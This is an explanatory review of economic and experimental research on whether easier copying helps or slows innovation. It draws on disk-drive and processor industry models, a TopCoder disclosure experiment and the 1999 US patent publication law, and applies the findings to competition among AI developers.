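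The exploration argument and the gambling models correspond to two motives that Richard Cyert and James March described in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). An organisation with spare resources can take on projects it could not otherwise justify, and one that performs worse than it hoped looks for a way to fix the problem. Henrich Greve's 2003 study of Japanese shipbuilders found support for both ideas in research and innovation, so both motives can exist in the same industry.

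A follower may explore because it has spare resources or because it is failing, and easier copying affects both motives by saving it money and improving its position. If exploration rises after copying gets easier, spare resources probably had the larger effect. A fall could mean either that failure was the main motive or that the follower spent the savings elsewhere. Separating the motives requires cases in which the follower's resources change but its position does not, or the reverse.

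| What happens to the follower | Exploration if spare resources drive it | Exploration if failure drives it |
|---|---|---|
| It receives a large investment, and its gap to the leader stays the same | Rises | Stays the same |
| The leader pulls ahead, and the follower's spare resources stay the same | Stays the same | Rises |
| Copying gets cheaper, and the follower catches up | Rises | Falls |
| Copying gets cheaper, but the leader speeds up and the gap stays the same | Rises | Stays the same |

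The most useful evidence would come from a follower whose catch-up costs fell while its gap to the leader stayed the same. If it then started more projects on neglected branches, spare resources would be a better explanation than the size of the gap. Total research spending would not show whether this had happened, since a follower could spend more on the leader's approach.

The prediction for failure also depends on the follower's goal. A developer that catches up with the leader has succeeded if it only wanted to match the leader, but it is still failing if it wants to overtake everyone. The goal can also change during a contest. *The Liability of Leading*, a study of risk-taking in the Tournament of Champions on the television quiz Jeopardy!, found that leaders focused on the result they hoped for, while followers shifted their attention between that result and staying in the contest.

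Failure can also lead to imitation instead of exploration. In *From Individual to Social Imitation*, Almirall and Tucci (2026) cite earlier research in which organisations turn to others' experience when their own performance falls short. If copying is cheap, a struggling follower may copy the leader sooner and abandon an unusual approach that needed more time.

### Whether sharing makes everyone search in the same place

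Followers who keep exploring may all explore the same thing. If the four followers in the break-even example repeated the same experiments on one branch, the field would learn no more from their 40 units than from 10, and the requirement would return to 2. A forum post, *We’re quite lucky that labs are building AI*, observes that AI laboratories already work in similar ways, such as by all using Transformers, and that closed research makes their work less alike. The author welcomes the similarity because it gives safety researchers fewer kinds of system to study, but it would hinder exploration.

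The best-known model of this problem comes from Lazer and Friedman's *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise* (2007), which simulates a group of problem solvers working on a problem whose parts affect each other. In AI, for example, a new training method and a new dataset might each make results worse on its own, but together beat everything tried so far. A team that changes one thing at a time and keeps only improvements would never find the combination.

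Lazer and Friedman simulated groups of problem solvers. In each round, a solver looked at the solutions of those it was linked to and copied the best one if it was better than its own. Otherwise it tried a small change to its own solution and kept the change if it helped. They compared a group in which everyone could see everyone else with one in which each member could see only a few near neighbours. The fully connected group did better at first but worse in the long run, because a fairly good solution spread through the whole group before anyone had found a better one elsewhere. After that, everyone was searching in the same area.

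Mason and Watts (2012) found the opposite with people. They ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 searched a hidden map for the best spot. Each player could see the choices and scores of three neighbours, and each group was connected in one of eight networks. Groups did better in networks that spread information quickly, even though the map had features that should have favoured slow ones. However, the experiment did not vary how many others each player could copy, so it is a weaker test of a field where everyone can see everyone's results.

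The rule people use to learn from others can also explain the disagreement. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* reports simulations of ten networks, in which slow networks did better when members copied whoever had the best solution, and fast networks did better when members adopted the most common solution among their contacts. Competing AI developers are more likely to copy the best model than the most common one, so the rule that favours slow sharing is probably more relevant to them.

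An experiment with working data scientists supports this. Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, ran 16 competitions on difficult statistical modelling problems and varied how efficiently information could travel between participants. As in Lazer and Friedman's simulation, participants generally adopted a solution only if it was better than their own. The groups with inefficient networks consistently found better solutions. The subject matter is fairly close to AI research, but the participants did not have to pay for their own experiments, so the study could not measure how they would have used any savings.

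The effect of sharing depends on what people share as well as how fast they share it. Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015), in *Network Structure and Performance in Information and Solution Spaces*, found that the same network can widen a group's search for facts and narrow the range of theories its members consider. Members who know which facts others have can look for new ones, but they tend to settle on the same interpretation when they see each other's theories. By analogy, a laboratory that published the results of its failed experiments might save others work without drawing them towards its own approach, while one that released a finished training recipe might save them work and also draw them towards that approach.

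The timing of copying also matters. In the simulations in *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), groups that only copied often did worse than the same people working independently. Groups that collaborated could combine different perspectives to find solutions that no member would have reached alone. Collaboration raised the group's best solution, which corresponds to the frontier, while copying raised the average. Groups could get both benefits by collaborating first and copying later. In a fully connected group, one round of copying at the end was enough to bring everyone up to the best member's level. Rival AI developers are unlikely to agree on such a schedule, but the result suggests that copying does less harm when different approaches have had time to develop.

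Followers can also reduce convergence by copying selectively. In Almirall and Tucci's simulations, firms improved their own methods until no small change helped, then borrowed from others. Some took practices distilled from many successful firms and checked which would fit their existing methods before adopting one. On problems whose parts strongly affected each other, this improved both the average performance and the best solution anyone found. Adopting the same practices without checking did no better than copying a single successful firm. Almirall and Tucci point out that the model does not represent the AI industry, but it shows that firms can copy others and still find better solutions.

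### Research that rivals can use

The exploration argument also requires that the follower's discoveries be useful to others. *Knowledge Generality, Competition and Growth* (Shi, 2025) distinguishes general research, which many firms and industries can build on, from firm-specific research, which mostly helps the firm that does it. In this model, a leader's general research helps its follower catch up, but only if the follower also does general research, because that is how it learns to use outside knowledge. Leaders therefore prefer firm-specific research, and followers put a larger share of their effort into general research.

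This result partly supports the exploration argument, because easier spillovers lead followers to do more general research, whereas free copying in the step-by-step model leads them to do less research of any kind. But followers do this research partly to absorb what the leader knows, so some of it is catching up rather than exploration. General research can also take place in a field that is already crowded.

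Shi tested the prediction with patents that American firms applied for between 1980 and 2018. A patent's generality score is one minus the sum of the squared shares of its later citations that come from each technical field. A patent cited by only one field scores 0, and one with citations spread evenly over ten fields scores 0.9. An Oracle patent on software that uses a device's location scored 0.83, and an IBM patent on clearing a stack scored 0.18. On average, the largest firm in an industry scored 0.028 lower than the others. This difference is in the predicted direction but is only about an eighth of the normal variation between firms.

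A second test used non-compete agreements, which stop employees from moving to a rival for a set period. American states changed how strictly they enforced these agreements at different times between 1991 and 2014. After stricter enforcement, the generality of leaders' patents rose by 0.021 and that of followers' patents fell by 0.016. If the effect also runs in reverse, followers do more general research and leaders do less when staff can more easily take their knowledge to rivals. This gives some support to the idea that easier catch-up changes the direction of research, though patents leave out much of what AI developers discover.

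When Shi fitted the model to the American economy of the late 1990s, growth first rose and then fell as spillovers within an industry became more efficient. It fell because leaders cut their general research so much that other industries had less to learn from, and followers' extra research did not make up for the loss. But the effect was small. Growth stayed within about 3% of its starting rate as efficiency ranged from half to three times its original level.

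Shi also compared ways of subsidising general research in industries where it is relatively cheap. Subsidising leaders, funded by a 15% profit tax, raised annual growth from 1.66% to 1.82%. Subsidising followers produced about two thirds of that gain, because leaders responded by cutting their own general research. In the break-even example, this would correspond to a leader cutting the work its rivals learn most from, so each lost unit would set the field back more than the loss of an average one.

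## Disk drives and PC processors: who innovated, the leader or the follower

The arguments about easier catch-up differ in how hard they assume leaders and followers work at innovation. The disk drive industry is a good place to check those assumptions, because progress is easy to measure and a trade publication, the DISK/TREND Report, recorded manufacturers around the world from the late 1970s to the late 1990s. A disk drive stores a computer's data on spinning disks. Manufacturers competed to increase storage density, the amount of data that fits on a given area of disk, because the firm with the densest drives could take customers from its rivals.

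### Trailing firms in the disk-drive race

In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, Lerner (1997) found that disk drive firms behind the technological leader innovated more than the leader did. He controlled for technological opportunity, limits on firms' finances, and turnover among firms. The pattern was weaker when firms made drives for their own computers and when many new firms were entering the industry. Rivalry between particular firms may matter less in both situations, so the weaker pattern there supports the idea that trailing firms were responding to their position in the race.

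One explanation is that a leader has less to gain from a better product. Suppose the leader earns 60 a year and a follower earns 20, and a denser drive would earn 80 for the firm that makes it first. The leader would gain 20 and the follower 60, so the follower has more reason to invest. But if the leader expects the follower to succeed, and losing the race would cut the leader's earnings to 10, winning is worth 70 to the leader instead of 20.

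Followers can innovate more than the leader without speeding up the frontier. If a follower starts with half the leader's density and improves by 40% a year while the leader improves by 20%, it takes about four and a half years to match the leader. Until then, all of its innovation is catch-up. Lerner's result is about which firms innovate, so it doesn't show how fast the frontier would have moved without the followers.

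*Knowledge Diffusion through Employee Mobility* (Franco and Filson, 2000) summarises Lerner's evidence from the 1970s and 1980s that firms close behind the leaders tended to catch up, while those further behind were more likely to leave the industry. Many earlier models of research races could not represent this pattern because a firm's accumulated knowledge did not affect its behaviour during the race. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) presents a model in which it does, and the firm that is behind tries to catch up under some conditions.

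Later data on disk drives look different. Wu (2011), in *Innovation Incentives and Competition in the Hard Disk Drive Industry*, used data from 2005 to 2010 to compare firms whose drives had been above the median capacity in the previous quarter with firms whose drives had been below it. The firms above the median made larger improvements on average in all seven product categories. In desktop drives, they added 124 gigabytes to their maximum capacity per quarter, compared with 99 for the others. But Wu measured gains in gigabytes, so a firm with larger drives could add more while improving by a smaller percentage.

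The age of a technology may also help explain the difference. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* tested a racing model on disk drives from 1977 to 1997. Small firms brought their own innovations to market when they pioneered a new generation of drives or improved a young one. In mature generations they licensed their innovations instead, and the leaders tended to stay ahead.

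### Know-how that left with employees

Staff moves were an important channel for spillovers in this industry. Franco and Filson cite a count of about 40 disk-drive companies founded by former employees of existing manufacturers over 20 years, roughly a quarter of all entrants. One manufacturer, Shugart, had seven such descendants. Six were still operating in 1991, including the four largest firms selling drives to American computer makers.

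In Franco and Filson's model, such departures need not discourage research, because employees pay in advance for what they learn. A researcher accepts a lower wage at a more advanced firm for the chance to learn something valuable enough to start a company with. The lower wage gives the employer some compensation for the spillover, and society is better off the more easily employees learn.

This result depends on everyone knowing how advanced each firm is, and on firms having no other way to copy each other. The result suggests that the incentive effect may be smaller when knowledge spreads through staff than through products. A developer can pay researchers less because of what they will learn, but it can't collect anything from a rival that reconstructs its method from a published hint.

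### Why established drive makers were late

As well as increasing density, the disk-drive industry moved to smaller disks, from 14 inches across to 8, then 5.25, 3.5 and 2.5. To make each new size, a firm had to redesign the drive and build new assembly lines. Only about half of the established firms ever did so, and those that did were about two years later than new entrants.

Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, studied why established firms were slower than entrants to adopt a new technology, using the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives in desktop computers between 1981 and 1998. He separated three forces. The first is cannibalization, which gives an established firm less to gain from the new drive because it takes sales from the firm's old one, while an entrant has no old sales to lose. The second is preemption, the motive to move early and discourage rivals from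 following. The third is any difference between established firms and entrants in the cost of adopting the new technology.

Igami first estimated how readily buyers switched between the two sizes and used this to calculate what each firm would earn for any given number of competitors. He then found the adoption costs that best explained when firms entered, adopted the new size or left. Finally, he simulated the industry with one force removed at a time. He concluded that cannibalization explains at least 57% of the gap between established firms and entrants.

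An earlier draft, Igami (2013), reports the simulated gaps, measured as the percentage of entrants that had adopted the new size minus the percentage of established firms that had, averaged over the years. The gap was 10.32 percentage points in the model fitted to the data. Without cannibalization it fell to 5.27, about half. Removing the preemption motive and removing the cost difference each widened it, to 16.45 points in one simulation and 51.73 in the other. The preemption motive and the cost difference had therefore both led established firms to adopt sooner.

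The cost estimates are harder to interpret because an entrant's cost may include entering the industry as well as innovating. In the model's units, adoption cost an established firm 1.99 and an entrant 4.60, which suggests that established firms had the advantage. But an entrant could recover about 4.00 by leaving the industry and selling what it had built. If that 4.00 was the cost of entering, innovation itself cost the entrant only 0.60, and entrants may have been better at it.

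Widespread catch-up also discouraged the firms that had not yet adopted 3.5-inch drives. The estimated chance that an established firm would adopt them in a given year rose to 37% shortly before 1988, as demand for personal computers was taking off. It then dropped to 1%, because about a dozen firms were already making the drives and one more producer could expect little profit.

Igami's study is about adopting a known technology, not discovering a new one. Manufacturers shared a roadmap of future drive sizes, so established firms knew what the next product would be but often still didn't make it. Lack of knowledge was not their main obstacle, so more spillovers of the same kind would probably have made little difference. The exploration argument has a similar weakness, because a follower that learns about a promising approach still needs a reason to pursue it.

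In the draft's policy simulations, a ban on foreign drives slowed innovation and hurt consumers. Broad patents sometimes made society as a whole better off by keeping firms from spending money to enter a crowded market, rather than by increasing innovation.

### Intel with and without AMD

Dozens of companies competed in disk drives, while two, Intel and AMD, sold about 95% of PC processors. Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, asked whether frontier processors would have improved faster or slower with Intel alone. They fitted a model to prices, sales, research spending and processor speeds from 1993 to 2004, then removed AMD from it.

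Processors are durable goods, and 82% of computer purchases in 2004 were replacements, so a manufacturer competes with the chips its customers already own as well as with its rival. Even a monopolist has to keep improving its product, or few people would have a reason to buy another.

In the model, each firm tries every quarter to climb one step on a ladder of quality, and each step makes its processor 20% better. A firm that spends x on research succeeds with probability

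ax / (1 + ax),

where a is how productive its research is. Spillovers make a larger for a firm that is behind. At the estimated values, a firm that is k steps behind has its research productivity multiplied by 3.94√k. If a given budget offers the firm in front a 20% chance of success, the same budget offers an otherwise identical firm one step behind a 50% chance, and one four steps behind a 66% chance.

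Goettler and Gordon inferred this effect mainly from how close AMD stayed to Intel while spending only about a quarter as much on research. The two companies licensed a lot of technology to each other, which would have helped AMD keep up. But the estimate includes anything that made catching up easier than leading, so it doesn't measure copying directly.

The frontier advanced by an average of 0.599 steps per quarter with both firms in the market, and by 0.624, or 4.2% faster, with Intel alone. Without a rival, Intel could charge more, so it earned more each time customers upgraded to a better chip. This small gain in speed was expensive, since Intel alone spent about twice as much on research as the two firms did together.

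Consumers were still better off with AMD. The average price was $194 with both firms and $297 with Intel alone. The benefit that buyers received beyond what they paid was about $12 billion a year higher with competition, which is coincidentally also a 4.2% difference.

The result for innovation should carry less weight than the result for prices. AMD was present throughout the period, so Intel's behaviour without it is entirely simulated. When Goettler and Gordon assumed that firms set prices without considering how today's sales reduce tomorrow's demand, two firms innovated slightly faster than one, reversing the original result. Because the 4.2% difference depends on such assumptions, it is better evidence that AMD made little difference to the frontier than that it held Intel back.

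### Changing how easy it is to catch up

In the same study, Goettler and Gordon also varied the strength of spillovers, which bears more directly on the effect of easier copying. For this analysis, they replaced AMD with a second firm identical to Intel.

| Firms in the market | Spillover, compared with the estimate | Steps the frontier advances per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal firms | 100% | 0.50 |
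| Two equal firms | 40% | 0.69 |
| Two equal firms | None | 0.44 |
| Intel alone | Not applicable | 0.62 |

As spillovers increase from zero, the frontier's rate of advance first rises by more than half, then falls. At the estimated level of spillovers, it is more than a quarter below its peak rate. Two equal firms advance the frontier faster than a monopolist only when spillovers are moderate.

The incentive effect causes the slowdown at high levels of spillovers. When catching up was easy, being the leader instead of the follower was worth about $75 billion, because a firm that lost the lead could soon regain it. Without spillovers, it was worth more than $300 billion. In that case, firms fought hard for the lead at first, but one eventually got far ahead. A follower seven steps behind, facing a processor about 3.6 times as good as its own, stopped trying. The leader then slowed down too,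 because its rival was no longer a threat.

In the step-by-step model, copying helps by letting the follower catch up, which gets the leader innovating again. In Goettler and Gordon's model, the leader never stops innovating, and copying helps by keeping the follower innovating too. Followers do so even when spillovers are well below the estimated level, and spillovers beyond what they need only reduce the reward for leading.

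### Why the two industries point different ways

Separating catch-up from frontier progress resolves part of the conflict between disk drives, where followers seem to drive innovation, and processors, where the industry seems able to do without them. AMD's processors improved by an average of 11% a quarter and Intel's by 10.2%, so the smaller firm improved slightly faster in this industry as well. But Intel was level or ahead in about five out of every six quarters, and much of AMD's progress consisted of reaching performance levels that Intel had already reached.

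Competition from a company's own older products also affected the two industries differently. An established drive maker was still earning money from new sales of 5.25-inch drives, and a 3.5-inch drive would take some of those sales away, so it had a reason to wait. Intel had already been paid for the chips its customers owned and would earn nothing more from those customers until they upgraded, so it had a reason to release new chips quickly.

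Some of this contrast comes from how the models treat durability. Disk drives, like processors, last for years, but buyers in Igami's model choose afresh every year without considering the drives they already own. If he had modelled durability as Goettler and Gordon did, established drive makers in his model might have had an extra reason to innovate.

Entry was also much easier in disk drives than in processors, where it was rare and several small companies tried to break in and failed. Igami's records include 178 disk drive manufacturers over 23 years, and a new generation of drives could bring in firms with no old products to protect. Competition in disk drives later declined too, and Igami and Uetake (2016) studied how a dozen manufacturers merged into three over 20 years. They found a plateau-shaped relationship between competition and innovation, in which additional rivals made little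 difference beyond some point. Their simulations suggest that regulators should block mergers once five or fewer firms remain.

### How far AI resembles either industry

AI developers charge for most of their models by subscription or usage. A customer who is satisfied with last year's model keeps paying for it, whereas a satisfied owner of an old processor pays Intel nothing more. A lone AI developer would therefore feel less of the pressure that kept a lone Intel innovating. It would be more like the drive makers, whose existing product kept earning money.

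Open-weight models are a partial exception. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using them without paying the developer again, and the weights don't wear out. A developer that sells access to a new model has to offer something better than the free models its customers may already have, much as Intel had to make chips better than the ones it had already sold.

In Goettler and Gordon's simulations, innovation fell when processors wore out faster, whether there was one firm or two. It fell faster with two, though the simulations do not settle the effect of lower durability. With enough first-time buyers, two firms innovated faster than one, because a monopolist could sell to newcomers without improving its product. AI is still gaining new users quickly, so the finding that Intel would have innovated slightly faster as a monopolist may not apply to it.

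Compute is a larger difference. A few engineers who left a drive manufacturer could take its know-how and start a competing firm, but AI researchers who do the same also need enough chips to train a model. AMD kept up with Intel while spending a quarter as much on research, partly because spillovers made its research so productive. Mertens and colleagues found that performance at the AI frontier depended mostly on compute, so a follower with a quarter of the leader's compute would probably need better methods than the leader's to keep up, and it could not get those by copying alone.

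On an online forum, one person asked whether AI is like disk drives, and suggested that if followers innovate more than leaders in AI, we should expect a close race rather than a single developer far enough ahead to spend time and money on safety. Someone who had worked on models of such races replied that this was plausible for small gaps, but that followers who are far behind tend to give up. A large gap could then leave the leader in a position like a monopolist's. They added that it is hard to say where the cutoff between small and large gaps lies.

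In Goettler and Gordon's model, how far a follower can fall behind before it gives up depends on how easy it is to catch up. Without spillovers, a follower gave up at seven steps behind, but moderate spillovers were enough to keep it competing. Spillovers could also keep an AI developer competing if it is falling behind because it lacks the leader's methods. If it is falling behind because it can't afford the next training run, better access to those methods may not be enough.

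## A programming contest and a patent law: two tests of earlier disclosure

A programming contest and a change in American patent law come closer to isolating the effect of easier copying than the histories of disk drives and processors, where nobody changed how easy copying was while keeping everything else the same. In both the contest and the patent law change, competitors began to see each other's work sooner, and researchers could compare them with others for whom nothing had changed.

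Boudreau and Lakhani designed the contest in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (2015) to compare two kinds of sharing. Under final disclosure, others see work once it is finished, as with a patent or a journal article. Under intermediate disclosure, they see it while it is in progress, as with open-source software and the Human Genome Project, whose laboratories had to release DNA sequences within 24 hours of discovering them.

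### The contest

The problem came from Harvard Medical School. An immune cell builds the gene for its antibody by joining segments from three different sets, and insertions, deletions and mutations then alter the result. Contestants wrote programs to identify which segments had gone into each of 100,000 sequences, and their scores depended on accuracy and speed. Lakhani, Boudreau and colleagues removed the biology from the instructions and described the task as matching strings of letters, so that programmers could attempt it without knowing any immunology (*Prize-based contests can provide solutions to computational biology problems*, 2013).

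The contest ran for two weeks on TopCoder, a commercial platform for programming competitions, and 733 members signed up. Boudreau and Lakhani ranked them by past performance and, going down the list three at a time, randomly assigned one person to each of three groups, so the groups were about equally skilled. In the closed group, nobody could see anyone else's code, although scores and rankings were public. In the open group, every submission appeared immediately in a list with its score and author, and anyone in the group could read and reuse the code. The mixed group followed the closed rules in the first week and the open rules in the second. People competed only within their own group and did not know that other groups had different rules.

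Each group had $1,000 in prizes per week. In the closed group, the five best contestants received between $50 and $500 each. In the open group, half went to the five best contestants and half to the people whose code those five said they had used. Naming a source did not reduce a winner's own prize.

| | Closed | Mixed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted code | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
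| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best score (out of 100) | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Score needed to be in the top tenth | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Score needed to be in the top quarter | 24 | 39 | 38 |
| Median score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Openness reduced both participation and hours worked. About 14% of the people in the open group submitted at least one program, compared with 19% in the closed group. Participants in the open group also reported working fewer hours, an average of 10.0 compared with 14.1 in the closed group. Multiplying average hours by the number of participants gives roughly 330 hours of work in the open group and 650 in the closed group. These totals are approximate because only 60% of participants answered the survey about hours.

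The number of submissions fell even more, but it is a less reliable measure of effort. Someone in the open group could learn which ideas worked by reading other people's code and scores, without submitting anything. The prize rules may also have contributed, because the first prize for the best program was half as large in the open group, and a contestant could make up the difference only if other winners reused their code.

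The open group produced the best program despite its lower effort. Boudreau and Lakhani's 2013 working paper, *Cumulative Innovation & Open Disclosure of Intermediate Results*, reports that its average performance was higher too. Estimated roughly from the percentiles in the table, the average score was about 28 in the open group and 19 in the closed one. The median was slightly lower in the open group, so the gain came entirely from the stronger contestants. The difference was largest in the top tenth, which consisted of only three or four people.

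Contestants did better by building on each other's work. Of the 33 people who submitted code in the open group, 30 had looked at other people's programs, an average of 34 each. They did most of this reading in the first week, and they looked most at early programs with high scores. Three computer scientists who examined all the submissions found that the programs combined ten basic techniques in different ways, and that those using more techniques tended to score higher. A contestant who had a fast way to discard unlikely matches could therefore gain by adding someone else's way of comparing several letters at once.

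Lakhani said in a 2014 talk that the winning program came from the open group and that the next five were derived from it, according to notes in Joho the Blog's *Karim Lakhani on disclosure policies and innovation* (2014). The high scores near the top of the open group were closer to one discovery with several copies than to six separate ones. This is the reuse effect at its strongest, because the copies raised the average and each new attempt started from the best program so far.

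### How openness changed the search

The open group tried 19 approaches and the closed group tried 27, where an approach is a particular combination of the ten techniques. Some of this difference arose because the closed group submitted more than three times as many programs and so had more chances to try something different. Per submission, the open group tried about twice as many approaches.

Other measures suggest that openness also drew people towards the same ideas. The open group's submissions were as concentrated as if they were split equally among seven approaches, compared with ten for the closed group. All of the open group's submissions used approaches whose best result was above the median for the whole experiment. Most people's scores in the open group climbed together, close to the best score so far, while scores in the closed group rose and fell independently. Boudreau and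 Lakhani acknowledge that they could not fully separate this convergence from the effect of lower effort.

Contestants in the open group worked fewer hours and tried slightly fewer approaches each, an average of 1.67 instead of 1.96. This counts against the argument that followers will spend the effort they save on neglected branches. But a company that saves effort still has staff and computers to use, while a programmer who stops early just has more free time. The contest is therefore better evidence about how copying affects motivation than about how a company would use a fixed research budget.

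The narrower search did not hold the frontier back in this case, perhaps because good approaches to the problem were easy to find. Within two weeks, 30 of the 122 people who submitted code across all three groups had beaten the accuracy of MegaBLAST, a standard tool from the US National Institutes of Health. The fastest of the accurate programs ran nearly 1,000 times faster than MegaBLAST. Eight programs got about 80% of the segments right, close to the most the data allowed. A group that settled early on a good approach therefore had little to lose by ignoring the others. Boudreau and Lakhani warn that openness could leave everyone improving an inferior approach if the best one looks poor at first, as happened in Lazer and Friedman's simulations.

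### How far to trust one contest

The main weakness of the experiment is that each set of rules had only one group. Boudreau and Lakhani wanted groups large enough to show how a whole community would behave, so they could not repeat the comparison. Because everyone in the open group could copy everyone else, one exceptional programmer could raise many people's scores. If that person had been in the closed group, that group might have had the best scores instead. The findings on participation and hours are somewhat more reliable because they depend on many people's decisions, though one strong early entry could discourage many of those people.

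The mixed group fell between the other two in participation, submissions, approaches and best score, which is some evidence that openness caused the differences. It also had by far the highest median score. Working separately before sharing may have helped the typical contestant most, but with a single mixed group this could easily be chance.

Boudreau and Lakhani caution against concluding that openness generally produces better results at lower cost. They expect openness to increase reuse and reduce effort and variety in other settings too, but which effect is stronger will depend on the problem.

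The setting could have affected the size of the incentive effect. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent research, notes that TopCoder advertises itself as a place to compete, which may have made people less willing to share. In the comments, a reader asked what would have happened if each programmer had paid $25 to enter. People in the open group would have been less confident of winning, so the fee might have put off more of them. Contestants risked only their time, while a developer that has to pay for a large training run before knowing whether a method works has more to lose if others can copy the result.

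Openness also gives people a reason to hide their work until the last moment. The contest rules couldn't prevent this, because they made people share whatever they submitted but couldn't make them submit early. According to Joho the Blog's account of Lakhani's talk, one contestant admitted to holding back his work and felt bad about it. He won the top prize in the second week, but other contestants shamed him in the forums.

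### A law that made inventors publish sooner

The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 imposed earlier disclosure on a much larger scale. Before the Act, the US patent office kept an application secret until it granted the patent, which took more than three years on average, and never published the applications it rejected. Under the Act, the office publishes an application 18 months after filing. The rule applies to applications filed from 29 November 2000 and brought the United States into line with most other countries. Inventors who do not want patent protection abroad can opt out, but fewer than one in ten did so in the first few years.

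Congress hoped that early publication would help inventors waste less effort on work that others had already done. More than two dozen Nobel laureates opposed it in a letter to the Senate, arguing that it would weaken small inventors' protection against large corporations and discourage new inventions.

Rivals could learn from a published invention, but publication did not give them permission to use it. If the office later granted the patent in substantially the same form, its owner could claim royalties from anyone who had used the invention since publication. In the open group of the contest, by contrast, anyone could copy a whole program, change one line and submit it.

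Earlier publication can make research more profitable as well as less. *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2023) studies the Act's effects and includes a model in which an inventor may invest in an idea before learning that someone else has already applied to patent it. Suppose developing an idea into a patent worth 15 costs 10, but there is a 20% chance that a secret application already covers the idea and makes the work worthless. The inventor's expected profit is 0.8 × 15 − 10 = 2. If all pending applications are public, the inventor can check first and spend the 10 only when nobody else has applied, which raises the expected profit to 0.8 × (15 − 10) = 4.

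But rivals can now read this inventor's application too. If that reduces the value of the patent from 15 to 12.5, the expected profit falls back to 2, and any larger reduction leaves the inventor worse off than under secrecy. Early publication therefore encourages research if knowing about other people's work is worth more to inventors than keeping their own work secret.

### Comparing American patents with their European twins

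A simple comparison of patents from before and after the Act could mislead, because the technology boom of the late 1990s collapsed at about the same time. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu therefore studied inventions with patent applications in both the United States and Europe. The European Patent Office had always published applications after 18 months, so the Act changed when the American document appeared but not when the European one did. Since both documents describe the same invention, differences in quality between inventions cannot explain a change in one relative to the other.

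An earlier version of the study, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), covers 316,563 American patents filed between 1998 and 2003 and estimates that the Act brought publication forward by about two years on average. The 2023 version estimates about a year and a half.

American publication made a difference even though anyone could already read the European twin. Inventors seem to pay more attention to documents from their own country's patent office, especially when the foreign ones are in another language. When Hegde and colleagues used Japanese twins, the time before a patent's first citation fell by 37%, compared with 20% in the equivalent European comparison. They found a much smaller effect for inventions filed through an international system that passes documents directly to national patent offices. The main estimates probably understate what early publication would do for an invention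 that nobody could read about elsewhere.

After the Act, American patents received 14.7% more citations from later patents within ten years of publication than if they had followed the same trend as their European twins. The increase was 5.7% within five years, but citations fell slightly within three. The average time to the first few citations also fell by 25 to 29%, as would be expected when people could read applications earlier. The increase in the number of citations is better evidence that knowledge spread further, because the researchers started counting only once each document was public. Firms' citations to their own earlier patents, which they had always been able to read, showed no consistent change.

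### Closer to distant inventions, further from near copies

Hegde and colleagues also asked whether inventors moved towards published inventions or away from them. They used about 7,000 technical categories to measure how similar each patent was to those that other organisations filed in the same field 19 to 36 months later. They then ranked the later patents from least to most similar.

After the Act, similarity rose by about 12% for later patents in the middle of the ranking and by 3.4% for those three quarters of the way up, but fell by 2.1% for very close patents, at the 95th percentile. Inventors seem to have borrowed more from published work in general while avoiding inventions that were almost the same. The fall is less certain than the rises, because it disappears when similarity is measured by the patents' wording instead of their categories.

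There is also some evidence that inventors pursued fewer hopeless applications. Before the Act, about 25% of applications were abandoned or rejected. Afterwards, the rate was up to 1.3 percentage points below the earlier trend. The twins could not be used here because the sample included only successful American applications, so this estimate comes from a before-and-after comparison, which is more open to other influences.

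The same kind of comparison suggests that the typical patented invention became more modest. Patents drew on a narrower range of earlier technologies, and a smaller share of owners paid to renew them after three and a half years. This fits the researchers' model, in which a larger stock of public knowledge makes smaller ideas worth patenting. The increase in citations therefore does not necessarily represent faster progress at the frontier, since inventors may have been producing more small improvements to each other's work.

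### Less duplicated work

Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues (2020) measured duplication more directly in *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication*. When a patent examiner rejects a claim because it is not new or is obvious given an earlier invention, the examiner cites the earlier patent. The researchers counted how often each patent blocked later applications in this way. If early publication helps inventors avoid repeating each other's work, patents filed after the change should block fewer later claims.

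In their main analysis, they compared patents filed in the month before the rule took effect with those filed in the month after, using only inventions without foreign applications. Patents filed after the change blocked about 10 to 13% fewer claims in the United States and about 5 to 10% fewer in Europe. A comparison of European and American twins showed a reduction of about 7%. A third method, which compared American-only patents with those that also had foreign applications, showed a reduction of 3 to 4.5%, but early publication probably affected both groups. For patents whose inventors had opted out of publication, the researchers found no significant change once they matched them with similar patents from before the Act, as one would expect if publication caused the reduction.

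Fewer rejected claims do not necessarily mean less duplicated research. An inventor might spend a year on an idea, find a newly published application for the same thing and decide not to apply. The research is still wasted, and early publication saves only the time of lawyers and examiners. Lück and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and estimate that even then, early publication saved millions of professional hours over nine years, assuming at least ten hours for each avoided rejection. If companies also avoided the research itself, the savings could be worth billions of dollars a year, though they expect the true figure to be lower.

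The study found no fall in total research spending. If companies did avoid some duplicated work, they apparently spent the savings on other research instead of keeping them. The exploration argument depends on this kind of redirection, which the contestants in the open group did not make. But the study does not show which research the savings funded, so they could have gone to small improvements to published inventions rather than to work on neglected branches.

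### Did companies do more research or less?

Studies of the Act disagree about its effect on research spending. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu compared firms in fields where patents were granted slowly with firms in faster fields. Firms in slow fields had kept their applications secret for longer, so the Act brought their publications forward by more. After the Act, publicly listed firms whose grant delays were one standard deviation (about 16 months) longer increased their research spending by 4% relative to less affected firms. In the 2022 version of the study, they compare this to raising a research tax credit from 20% to 26%. The increase was largest in fields where new inventions quickly replaced old ones.

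Valentine (2019), in *Can Disclosure Regulation Impede Innovation?*, reached the opposite conclusion. Before the Act, some companies' inventions had typically stayed secret for more than 18 months, while others' were already public by that point, for example because the companies had also filed abroad. Compared with the second group, the first cut its research intensity (research spending relative to company size) by 10 to 13%. Cuts were larger where the Act brought publication forward by more.

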